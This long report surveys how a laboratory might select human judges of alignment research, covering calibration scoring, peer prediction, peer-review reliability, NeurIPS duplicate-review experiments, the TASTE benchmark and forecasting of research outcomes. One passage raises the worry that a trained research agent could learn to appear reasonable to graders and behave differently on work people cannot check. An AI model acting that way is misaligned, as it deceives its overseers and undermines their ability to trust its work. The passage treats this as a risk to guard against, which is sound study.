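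The emphasis on calibration is also doubtful for hiring. Nane and Cooke defend it with two imaginary forecasters, who both sort 1,000 days into ten equal groups with chances of rain from 5% to 95%. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days in every group below 50% and on 99% of the days in every group above. The second has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.17 by the formula used earlier), which Nane and Cooke consider a fault in the score. But the second forecaster, like verifier C, is the better hire, because they almost always know whether it will rain and a laboratory could correct their stated probabilities.

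### What experts conclude after discussion

A laboratory could treat the view that experts reach after long discussion as the right answer, and score candidates' earlier verdicts against it. For one dataset of conceptual arguments, for example, raters revised their scores after discussion. Discussion corrects slips, such as misreading a table, and spreads one person's discovery to the rest. Candidates should not take part in the discussion, because a persuasive candidate could convince the experts and then score well for agreeing with them.

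Discussion is much less likely to correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Physicists in 1870 would probably have kept believing in the aether no matter how long they discussed it, and would have marked down a candidate who doubted it. Modern experts share errors too. On one seed question in the ice-sheet study, the true value was near or above the top of the 90% range for 18 of the 20 experts. Nane and Cooke calculated that differences between questions explained 55% of the variance in where the true values fell within the experts' estimates, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

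Averaging experts' numbers without discussion may not give a stable criterion either. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that extreme errors appear to be so common among experts that the average may keep shifting as more experts join.

### Predicting other judges

Economists and psychologists have developed peer prediction, a way to score people without knowing the right answer by comparing their answers with other people's. In one version, reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups, and each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of another group. The hope is that each forecaster's best strategy is to work out the truth, because the careful people in the other group will be doing the same.

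Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested whether people forecast as well when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in an earlier tournament) as when rewarded for accuracy. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked ten questions, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19, that would be answered within a month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the panel, and the third could win prizes by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the accuracy group did better than the matching group by a small but significant margin.

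So the prospect of a reciprocal score can motivate people about as well as the prospect of a score based on the true answer. That comparison doesn't show whether the people with the best reciprocal scores are the most accurate, which a laboratory needs to know to select verifiers. Karger and his co-authors also used the method to estimate how 13 COVID-19 policies or bundles of policies would affect deaths, a question without a known answer. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters converged on similar recommendations, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since they earned their prizes by agreeing.

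The mathematics shows why shared errors are a problem. The researchers model a forecaster's payoff as:

payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f is the forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The model assumes that each forecaster's evidence is centred on the truth, so the best guess about other people's forecasts is also the best guess about θ. But if everyone's evidence is off by the same amount, f and f̄ shift together, f − f̄ stays the same, and everyone wins as much as before. On hard-to-supervise tasks, people do tend to err in the same direction.

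People may also agree without doing the work. If three forecasters win only when their answers match, they can win by all writing zero. Karger and his co-authors show that this strategy no longer works if everybody knows that at least one of them always makes a serious effort. Friends in different groups might also collude, but organisers can make this harder by keeping the groups anonymous.

For verifiers, the greatest danger is private knowledge, because someone who finds a fatal flaw that others will miss gets the best score by predicting that the paper will pass. The proposed remedy is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the flaw is subtle and each person has only a 1% chance of finding it, that chance rises to 61%.

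*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" method, which draws on knowledge that only some people have. It chooses the answer that is more popular than people predict. The podcast Data Skeptic illustrates this with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 65% of people say yes, but on average people expect 75% to say yes, then "no" is more popular than expected. "No" is also correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works here because people who know about Harrisburg also realise that many others will say Philadelphia.

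Prelec and his co-authors also intend the method for one-off questions, including panel decisions about scientific merit. A laboratory could ask verifiers whether a paper is sound and what share of their colleagues will say it is, then score them against the surprisingly popular verdict. This could reward the few who noticed a subtle flaw and expected most of their colleagues to miss it. It would not help if nobody noticed the flaw, or if those who did expected everyone else to notice it too.

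### From questions with answers to questions without

All these substitutes work only if people who judge well on questions that have answers also judge well on questions that don't. This is clearest for later outcomes and seed questions. It also applies to expert panels and reciprocal scoring, because someone has to choose the judges whose views will count, and Karger and his co-authors choose people with good records on questions that had answers.

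There is good evidence that skill carries over from one answerable question to another. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi shuffled the answers within each of their 49 panels 1,000 times, so that each shuffled expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If experts differed only by luck, a real panel's average calibration would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three panels, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

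Skill seems to carry over between subjects as well. Karger and his co-authors also gave their questions to 17 superforecasters, whose median error was −0.87, much better than any other group's. But the superforecasters spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, while the other groups spent about 40, so some of the advantage may have come from effort.

Other results suggest that skills can be quite narrow. Nane and Cooke found that better-calibrated experts tended to make best guesses closer to the truth, but the relation was weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.25. The experts with the closest guesses in each panel had a median calibration score of only 0.02. A test of calibration and a test of accuracy could therefore select different people, even if both used the same questions.

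These comparisons all use questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke note that analysts rarely observe the quantities they consulted the experts about, so they usually have to test the weights on additional seed questions. Cooke and his later co-authors accept that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if experts' scores depend on something specific to the seed questions.

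Clymer relies on a similar premise for AI agents that do research. He proposes training agents on questions that people can grade, in the hope that the habit of seeking the truth carries over to questions that people can't grade. Graders would look at how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the main uncertainties, and would avoid topics on which they already have strong opinions. They wouldn't need to know the right answer, but they would need to recognise good reasoning. A laboratory could grade human candidates the same way, although its graders might still mistake a familiar style of reasoning for a good one.

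Clymer acknowledges that an agent could learn to appear reasonable to people instead of seeking the truth, because both would earn good grades. Commenters on his post add that an agent may be able to tell which of its work people can evaluate, and behave differently on the rest. Human candidates can also learn what their examiners like, and may read more carefully if they know a paper is part of a test.

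He suggests checking whether the training worked by withholding data from after 2020 and seeing whether agents can rediscover the next five years of alignment research. Human verifiers can't forget what they have read, so a laboratory would have to test them on unpublished or future results. It could rank verifiers on easy questions, then check whether the ranking holds on questions that experts dispute now and experiments later settle. If the ranking didn't hold, the laboratory would have little reason to trust it on questions that no experiment will settle. If it did, that would support the premise, though the questions that experiments settle may be easier to judge than the others.

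## How far experts agree about the quality of research

A laboratory that has no right answer to check against often relies on what experts agree about. Researchers have measured expert agreement for decades in journal, grant and conference reviewing. There is less evidence on alignment research, and it is newer and comes mainly from two small tests.

### Journal and grant reviewers

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies, covering 19,443 manuscripts, in which two or more reviewers independently assessed the same work. The mean reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.34. In studies that reported kappa instead, the mean was 0.17, so reviewers achieved about a sixth of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Neither the academic field nor hiding the authors' names made a clear difference to how much reviewers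 agreed.

Even 0.34 is probably too high. Small studies tended to report higher reliability than large ones, which is what one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often went unpublished. A model that gives the large studies most of the weight puts the mean at 0.23, although it also assumes that every study was measuring the same underlying reliability, and the data contradict that. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how much averaging would help in each case, if reviewers' errors are independent:

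| Reviewers averaged | Reliability, starting from 0.23 | Highest possible validity | Reliability, starting from 0.34 | Highest possible validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, disputes that reviewers agree so little and attributes the low figures partly to kappa. Reviewers there usually recommended revision, which tends to lower kappa, and an alternative statistic showed much higher agreement. But the reviewers agreed substantially only about what to accept, not about what to reject, which matters most to a verifier.

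Reviewers also seem to agree least on the questions a verifier has to answer. In *Structured peer review*, 23 journals asked reviewers of 107 manuscripts to answer a fixed list of questions. Reviewers at least partly agreed 72% of the time about a manuscript's flow and structure, but only 53% of the time about whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% about whether the statistics were appropriate and well described.

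Grant reviewers agree with each other no more than journal reviewers do. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) lists single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.23 for medical research, though one study that modelled the review process in more detail found 0.80. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports single-review reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.29 across 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The funders used three to five reviewers for each application, but would need between 8 and 14 to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

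Differences in strictness explained almost none of this disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for how harsh the reviewer usually was, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Reviewers mostly disagreed about particular applications, so a laboratory that corrected for each verifier's overall leniency, as it could with verifiers A and B, might still be left with most of the disagreement.

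Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although the Norwegian researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may notice problems that others miss and then differ over how serious those problems are, or the funders may have sent them the hardest applications. Reviewers with a duty to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, which suggests that time and effort help a little.

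Agreement was much higher in an Australian trial that Bornmann and colleagues describe, in which a few paid readers with more expertise than the usual reviewers each read every proposal in their subfield. With 4.3 readers per proposal on average, their ratings of the applicants had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. Ratings of research may be less reliable than these ratings of people, whose past work the readers may have known. Still, the trial is a reason to have the same few verifiers read a whole batch of papers instead of giving each paper to whoever is free.

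### Two committees for the same paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021. The organisers secretly duplicated a random tenth of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and its own area chair, the person who recommends a decision. The two committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

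The agreement rate overstates how consistent the committees were, because both rejected most papers. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on about 35% of them. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.35, compared with 0.31 in 2014. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on about 27% of papers.

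Some of these papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. Disagreement falls to 16% if near misses, such as a borderline acceptance and a rejection, count as agreement. But for 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. One chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If both had chosen at random, the lists would have shared about one paper. This is a bad sign for direction-setting, which often means picking a few excellent ideas from many decent ones.

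The experiment's implications for verification are less clear. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless somebody had found a fatal flaw. This exception ruled out four papers, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Fatal flaws therefore came up in only 6 of the 203 disagreements, though nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed. Most of the other disagreements were probably about whether the work was interesting or important enough.

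The committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before reviewers had read the authors' replies and discussed the papers, and at 0.586 afterwards. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports from public records that a typical paper had four reviewers. From these figures, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.25 for a single reviewer, close to the figures for journals and grants.

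Huang cites measurements from another conference, ICLR, where reviewers of the same paper disagreed 9–10% less after the authors replied. If the same happened at NeurIPS, reviewers moved closer to the rest of their own committee during discussion, but not much closer to the other committee. A laboratory whose verifiers converge in a meeting could easily mistake this agreement for progress.

Even co-authors disagree about the merits of their own papers. When the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to rank their submissions, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed on which of two was better about a third of the time. Authors also gave their papers a median acceptance chance of about 70%, although the conference accepted about a quarter of submissions.

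According to Huang, the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. Huang made an indirect estimate with a simulation based on 134,912 public reviews from ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The simulation estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers, then generates scores for two imaginary committees. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend, although yearly submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. These figures may be a little low, because when Huang tested the method on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it gave 22%, while the real committees had disagreed on 27%.

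### Alignment researchers judging proposals

Baig and colleagues ran a similar test on alignment research when they built the TASTE benchmark. They started from 93 proposals that researchers wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team added some of its own. For each of the 45 questions they kept, the model wrote many new proposals, which were filtered down to three. The judges were ten researchers with six months to four years of experience, drawn from MATS, a fellowship in AI safety, and Constellation, a research centre.

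Four researchers scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores. They had about six minutes to score each proposal alone and another four to discuss it. The two pairs did not discuss the questions with each other, so each pair could act as held-out raters for the other. Comparing scores between pairs is a better check than measuring agreement within them, because partners who merely gave in to each other would not have moved closer to the other pair.

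On their first scores, researchers and held-out raters preferred the same one of two proposals 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The table shows how this changed with discussion and with the researcher's stated confidence:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
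| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all confidence levels went from 53% before discussion to 49% after, and improved only for strong-confidence preferences. Discussion may have taught researchers which of their opinions others would share, without making their opinions better on the whole. If so, a laboratory could act on the confident verdicts and treat the rest as guesses, but researchers had strong confidence in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

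The improvement from 59% to 68% could also easily be due to chance. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 11 points if the comparisons were independent. Many of them involve the same people and proposals, so the real margin is probably larger.

Baig and colleagues tested whether averaging scores could replace discussion, which takes time. They took the first scores that researchers had given with strong confidence and averaged them with their partners' first scores. Agreement with held-out raters was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds something that the separate scores don't contain. This may be right, but the 44 comparisons left after averaging are too few to settle it.

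To compare these percentages with the reliability of peer review, they have to be on the same scale. If scores follow a normal curve and two judges' scores correlate at r, the chance that they prefer the same one of two proposals is:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A reliability of 0.34 corresponds to 61% agreement, and 0.25 to 58%. The researchers' 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, although with 370 comparisons, a true reliability of 0.25 is just about plausible. So on a quick first reading, alignment researchers agreed about proposals no more than reviewers usually agree about papers, and possibly much less.

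Part of the reason may be that the proposals were too alike, which would lower any judge's measured reliability. They all came from one model, filtering had reduced the candidates for each question from 80 to 3, and researchers gave 72% of the proposals a 2 or a 3. But a laboratory choosing between ideas from its own agents would often have the same problem, because it would probably also filter out the weak ones first.

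Low agreement among judges can make a comparison meaningless. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and reworded human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but this doesn't show that they were equally good, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. The result would have looked much the same if one kind had been clearly better and the researchers had been unable to tell.

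### Individual researchers

The average could hide large differences in how well the ten researchers judged, but a laboratory could not have used these data to choose its best verifier. Before discussion, individual researchers' agreement with held-out raters ranged from 45% to 61%. Each figure rests on only 12 to 53 comparisons, and the spread is no wider than chance would produce if all ten had the same underlying rate.

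After discussion, seven researchers still had strong-confidence preferences. All seven agreed with held-out raters more often on these preferences than on their first scores overall. Baig and colleagues find this reassuring, but the gains in agreement ranged from 2 to 40 percentage points, and the largest was for a researcher with only seven such preferences. More than half of the preferences came from one person, whose agreement rose from 59% to 62%.

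### What the 77% measures

Human accuracy on TASTE is 77%, far above the 53% on first scores, but the 77% covers only the 92 pairs of proposals in the final benchmark. Each pair had a researcher who was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and whose scores for them differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, and held-out raters' scores agreed with it 77% of the time.

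With four researchers judging three proposals for each of 45 questions, there were up to 540 comparisons between proposals for the same question, but only 19 met these conditions. Most of the benchmark therefore pairs proposals written for different questions. Often no held-out rater had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues picked a score for each at random from the available raters, which probably adds noise. They found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

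The figure also depends on a few proposals and a few people. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement is about 70% over the other 52 pairs. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 correct answers, and four supplied none. The benchmark therefore depends heavily on two people's preferences, although others checked their answers.

So other researchers agree with a colleague who is sure of a large difference roughly 77% of the time. This figure is weak evidence of how well the same researchers would judge an ordinary pair of proposals. A laboratory would be mistaken to expect a new verifier to be right 77% of the time, because most cases are less clear and agreeing with a colleague isn't the same as being right.

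### Why the researchers disagreed

The researchers' discussions were recorded, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
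| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Discussion can resolve these quickly, and a second reading or a literature search might too. Discussion is less likely to resolve disagreements about how much each criterion matters. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step that others could build on, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. Neither could point to a mistake the other had made, so a laboratory that wants consistent verdicts would have to decide for itself how much weight to give novelty.

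When experts have different expectations about facts, one side is usually wrong. Baig and colleagues suggest reducing this kind of disagreement by giving researchers proposals closer to their own specialty, but the Norwegian results give some reason to doubt that this would work.

### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Some researchers hope to get more agreement by asking a narrower question. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can often agree about how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of happiness are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this is a sensible objection, and that it is nearly irrelevant to someone who defended the theory only for finite cases.

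The LMCA dataset consists of short texts that defend a position, each with one or more critiques. The topics include AI safety, ethics and decision theory. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as how central the point it attacks is to the position, how much it weakens the argument and whether its claims are correct. They also give an overall rating. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts.

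To see how far raters agreed, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 texts. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. The raters first worked separately, then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were supposed to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

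The researchers measured the distance between each person's ratings and the group's final average, where 0 means identical ratings. Across raters, it ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 for first ratings and from 0.058 to 0.069 for final ratings. GPT-5, the best AI model at the time, was at 0.169. In the final ratings, any two raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques they had originally disagreed about strongly. The three large disagreements that remained were about what a text meant, how compelling an intuition was, and whether the position already accounted for the critique.

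Discussion may account for only part of the improvement. Emery Cooper, who has rated nearly the whole dataset, rechecked most of her ratings before the meetings, with AI models' ratings for comparison. This alone reduced the distance between her ratings and the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought rechecking her work had helped much more than seeing the AI ratings. If other raters are similar, a laboratory could get much of the benefit by asking each verifier to recheck their ratings before any meeting.

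The final agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the average is made up of the raters' own final ratings. All the raters took part in the same discussion, so there was no outside group like the second pair in TASTE. Four of the raters wrote the paper, and the other two were colleagues thanked in it for helpful discussions. They knew one another's ways of thinking, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. However, the raters sometimes agreed about how strong a critique was while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was true, and shared opinions can't explain that agreement.

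The team estimates from the agreement between raters that perfect ratings would correlate with the human ones at about 0.85. This implies a reliability of about 0.72, nearly three times that of a NeurIPS reviewer. Asking about arguments instead of whole papers may well have raised agreement, as may the detailed rubric. But the critiques probably also varied far more in quality than the TASTE proposals did. Those written by AI were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote itself were almost always strong. Raters could often tell the two apart, so some of their agreement may have come from recognising the author.

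### AI models on the same tests

AI models have done much better on the arguments than on the proposals. On TASTE, Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the human label on 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 51%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so few of the differences between models are meaningful. The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because the models answered alone while the human scores came after discussion.

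*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests, one of logical consistency and one of decision theory. The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100, but because the human ratings are noisy, even an ideal model would score only about 91. In August 2026 Opus 5 led with 73.6. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues expected models to start reaching the ceiling on LMCA about a year later. Opus 5 led this index but scored close to chance on the test of judging proposals, so a model's score for judging arguments may be a poor predictor of how well it judges proposals.

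### What agreement can prove

The average NeurIPS reviewer's scores have a reliability of about 0.25, so they can correlate with the papers' true quality at no more than 0.5. For the first scores in TASTE, the limit would be about 0.3.

Reviewers who agree with one another aren't necessarily right. At the German medical journal, reviewers often agreed, but their recommendations had no association with how often other researchers later cited the papers. This doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because citations are a poor measure of soundness.

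Experts in alignment research could easily agree because they learned the same standards. TASTE instructed researchers to judge as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship, and to give the top score to ideas that would make a good post on the company's alignment blog. Two researchers who knew the blog well might then agree because they both knew what Anthropic likes. Similarly, when Baig and colleagues showed AI models examples of past scores, some models often predicted a researcher's preferences more from that person's habits, such as marking down projects that relied on synthetic data, than from the quality of the project.

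Some researchers who study peer review see very high agreement as a bad sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote one who thinks it shows that some reviewers are redundant, and another who argues that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents more views of what good research is. Both arguments are reasonable if reviewers disagree because they notice different things, but weaker if the disagreements come from misreading, as about one in six did in TASTE. A laboratory can only tell these causes apart by asking verifiers for their reasons as well as their scores.

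It can also look for disagreements that evidence could settle. Researchers in TASTE disagreed most often because they had different expectations about facts, including how well techniques would generalise. Experiments could test many of these expectations and show which researchers were right.

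## Predicting which research ideas will work

The simplest way to score judgment against experiments is to ask people to predict results before they know them. The results don't depend on what other experts think, so a candidate gains nothing by sharing the examiner's opinions. This makes prediction the cleanest test of research judgment, but it covers only part of a verifier's job. Someone who can predict that a method will raise a score may still misjudge whether the score measures anything important.

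### Choosing between two methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts and AI models the same prediction task. They collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. They described each method without its results and asked which one had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The experts were 25 researchers in natural language processing, five on each of five topics, including alignment. About two-thirds had published on their topic. Together, the experts judged 45 pairs, and each person spent about nine minutes on a pair.

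| Who predicted | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five researchers on the topic | 48.9% |
| Best single researcher on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search for papers | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was right about 22 pairs of 45, which is what coin flips would give. But 45 pairs is a small test, and a majority vote that was right 60% of the time would still score this badly about one time in twelve. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the same trained model got 77% on the full set of 1,585. The results rule out the experts being right 80% of the time, but they could still have modest skill.

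### The best of five guessers

The 60% for the best researcher on each topic might suggest that each group contained somebody with real skill. Wen and colleagues present it as a ceiling on human performance, and they chose the best researchers using the same pairs that they scored them on. With five people and only about nine pairs per topic, somebody will usually do well by luck. If all five flip coins, the expected score of the luckiest is:

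expected best score = (1/9) × Σ [1 − F(k)⁵], summed over k = 0 to 8

Here F(k) is the chance that one guesser gets k or fewer of the nine pairs right. The best of five coin-flippers would score 69% on average, nine points higher than the best researchers' 60%. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of the 25 researchers had skill.

Coin-flippers would do as badly as 60% only about one time in twenty. The likely reason is that the researchers often gave the same answers, which leaves fewer chances for one of them to get lucky. On average, 75.1% of their answers matched the majority answer for the pair. This sounds like strong agreement, but each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five coin-flippers split 3–2 with a probability of 20/32, 4–1 with a probability of 10/32 and 5–0 with a probability of 2/32, so they match their own majority 69% of the time:

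(20 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 2 × 5) / (32 × 5) = 0.69

The researchers agreed only slightly more than chance would explain over 45 pairs. The 75.1% implies that any two of them gave the same answer 55% to 63% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare the 75.1% with agreement between NeurIPS committees, but this is misleading because neither committee's decision counted towards the other's.

The researchers had something in common that didn't help them identify the better method, possibly a bias toward impressive mathematics. When the more mathematically complex method in a pair had lost, its complexity often misled the researchers but not the trained model.

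In a web design study, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 practitioners judged which of two versions of a web page had won more customers in a live trial. They agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.53) but did no better than chance at picking the winner. Their errors overlapped so much that the 15 opinions were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The paper comes from a company that sells AI predictions of this kind.

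A laboratory that wants to find a skilled individual needs a much longer test. Suppose one of five candidates is right 70% of the time and the other four guess. After nine pairs, the top scorer will be the skilled candidate only about 56% of the time, if the laboratory breaks ties at random. Distinguishing a candidate who is right 60% of the time from one who guesses takes about 150 pairs, or more than 20 hours at nine minutes a pair. However long the test is, the laboratory should choose the candidate on one set of pairs and measure their accuracy on another.

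### How predictable the results are

Experts might score at chance because nobody could do better. The trained model's 77% suggests otherwise, as does later work.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models on about 10,600 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. Their best model picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner with the two methods shown in both orders, so a model that guessed each time would score 25%. Wen and colleagues applied the same rule to their models but not to the researchers, so their comparison of the two slightly favours the researchers.

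Mule and colleagues' model was more accurate when the two methods' scores were further apart. It was right about 71% of the pairs whose scores differed by one standard deviation, and about 86% of those that differed by two. Its ability was fairly specific to language processing. On tasks in other fields, such as molecular chemistry, its accuracy fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's.

Correct predictions didn't always come with good reasons. One version of the model was right on 67% of Wen and colleagues' pairs, but it often explained that a method would win because it was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. People can also be right for bad reasons, so a laboratory should ask candidates to explain their predictions and check whether the explanations are sound.

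Asking how large an idea's effect will be gives more information than asking which idea will win. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict how much each of 269 changes to a program would alter its score. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variance in the score changes. It got the direction right 82% of the time, but half the ideas came from a model told to make the score worse, which probably made the task easier than choosing among ideas all meant to help. If effects and predictions follow a normal curve, picking the idea the model ranks highest gives, on average, 70% (√0.49) of the gain from the best idea available.

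Opus 5.5 did much better on some tasks than others. It explained 94% of the variance on a task about detecting abusive comments, but only 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. No people took the test, so nobody knows whether experts would vary as much. If they do, a verifier's record on one kind of experiment may be a poor predictor of their performance on another.

Even a perfect forecaster will get some results wrong, because the same experiment can give different scores when repeated. To measure this variation, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran 24 experiments nine times each. It also asked models to predict 1,173 results, and measured their errors relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Assuming that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone would give a perfect forecaster an error of at least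 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two.

Good researchers seem to account for this noise. In another part of the same study, human experts chose experiments for an AI agent to run. The most successful of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

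It is less clear what helps forecasters improve. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that records of earlier experiments could improve models' rankings of new ones more than switching models or reasoning for longer did. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts. In Wen and colleagues' study, however, summaries of whole papers raised untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 53%. A laboratory could cheaply test whether records help people by giving all candidates a description of a new experiment and only some of them a log of past ones.

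### How verdicts change once someone does the work

Choosing between two finished methods is easier to score than judging a proposal, because someone has already done the experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid for the experiments instead. They gave 43 researchers randomly assigned ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones that reviewers had given the original proposals:

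| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

A laboratory that funded ideas by their first scores would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse. With 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead is too small to be certain, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

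Individual ideas' scores before and after they were carried out were mostly weakly correlated. For the AI ideas, excitement beforehand even had a moderate negative correlation with excitement afterwards. Part of this is probably noise, since reviewers' scores are unreliable both times. But random noise would have affected human and AI ideas alike, so the much larger fall in the AI ideas' scores shows that reviewers had systematically overrated them beforehand.

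The reviewers' comments suggest how this happened. When they read proposals, they often assumed the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that the paper's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". They rarely mentioned weak baselines, unsuitable metrics or high computing costs until they saw the finished work. A laboratory could ask verifiers to record separate estimates of the probability that a method will work and its value if it does. It could then score the probability against the result.

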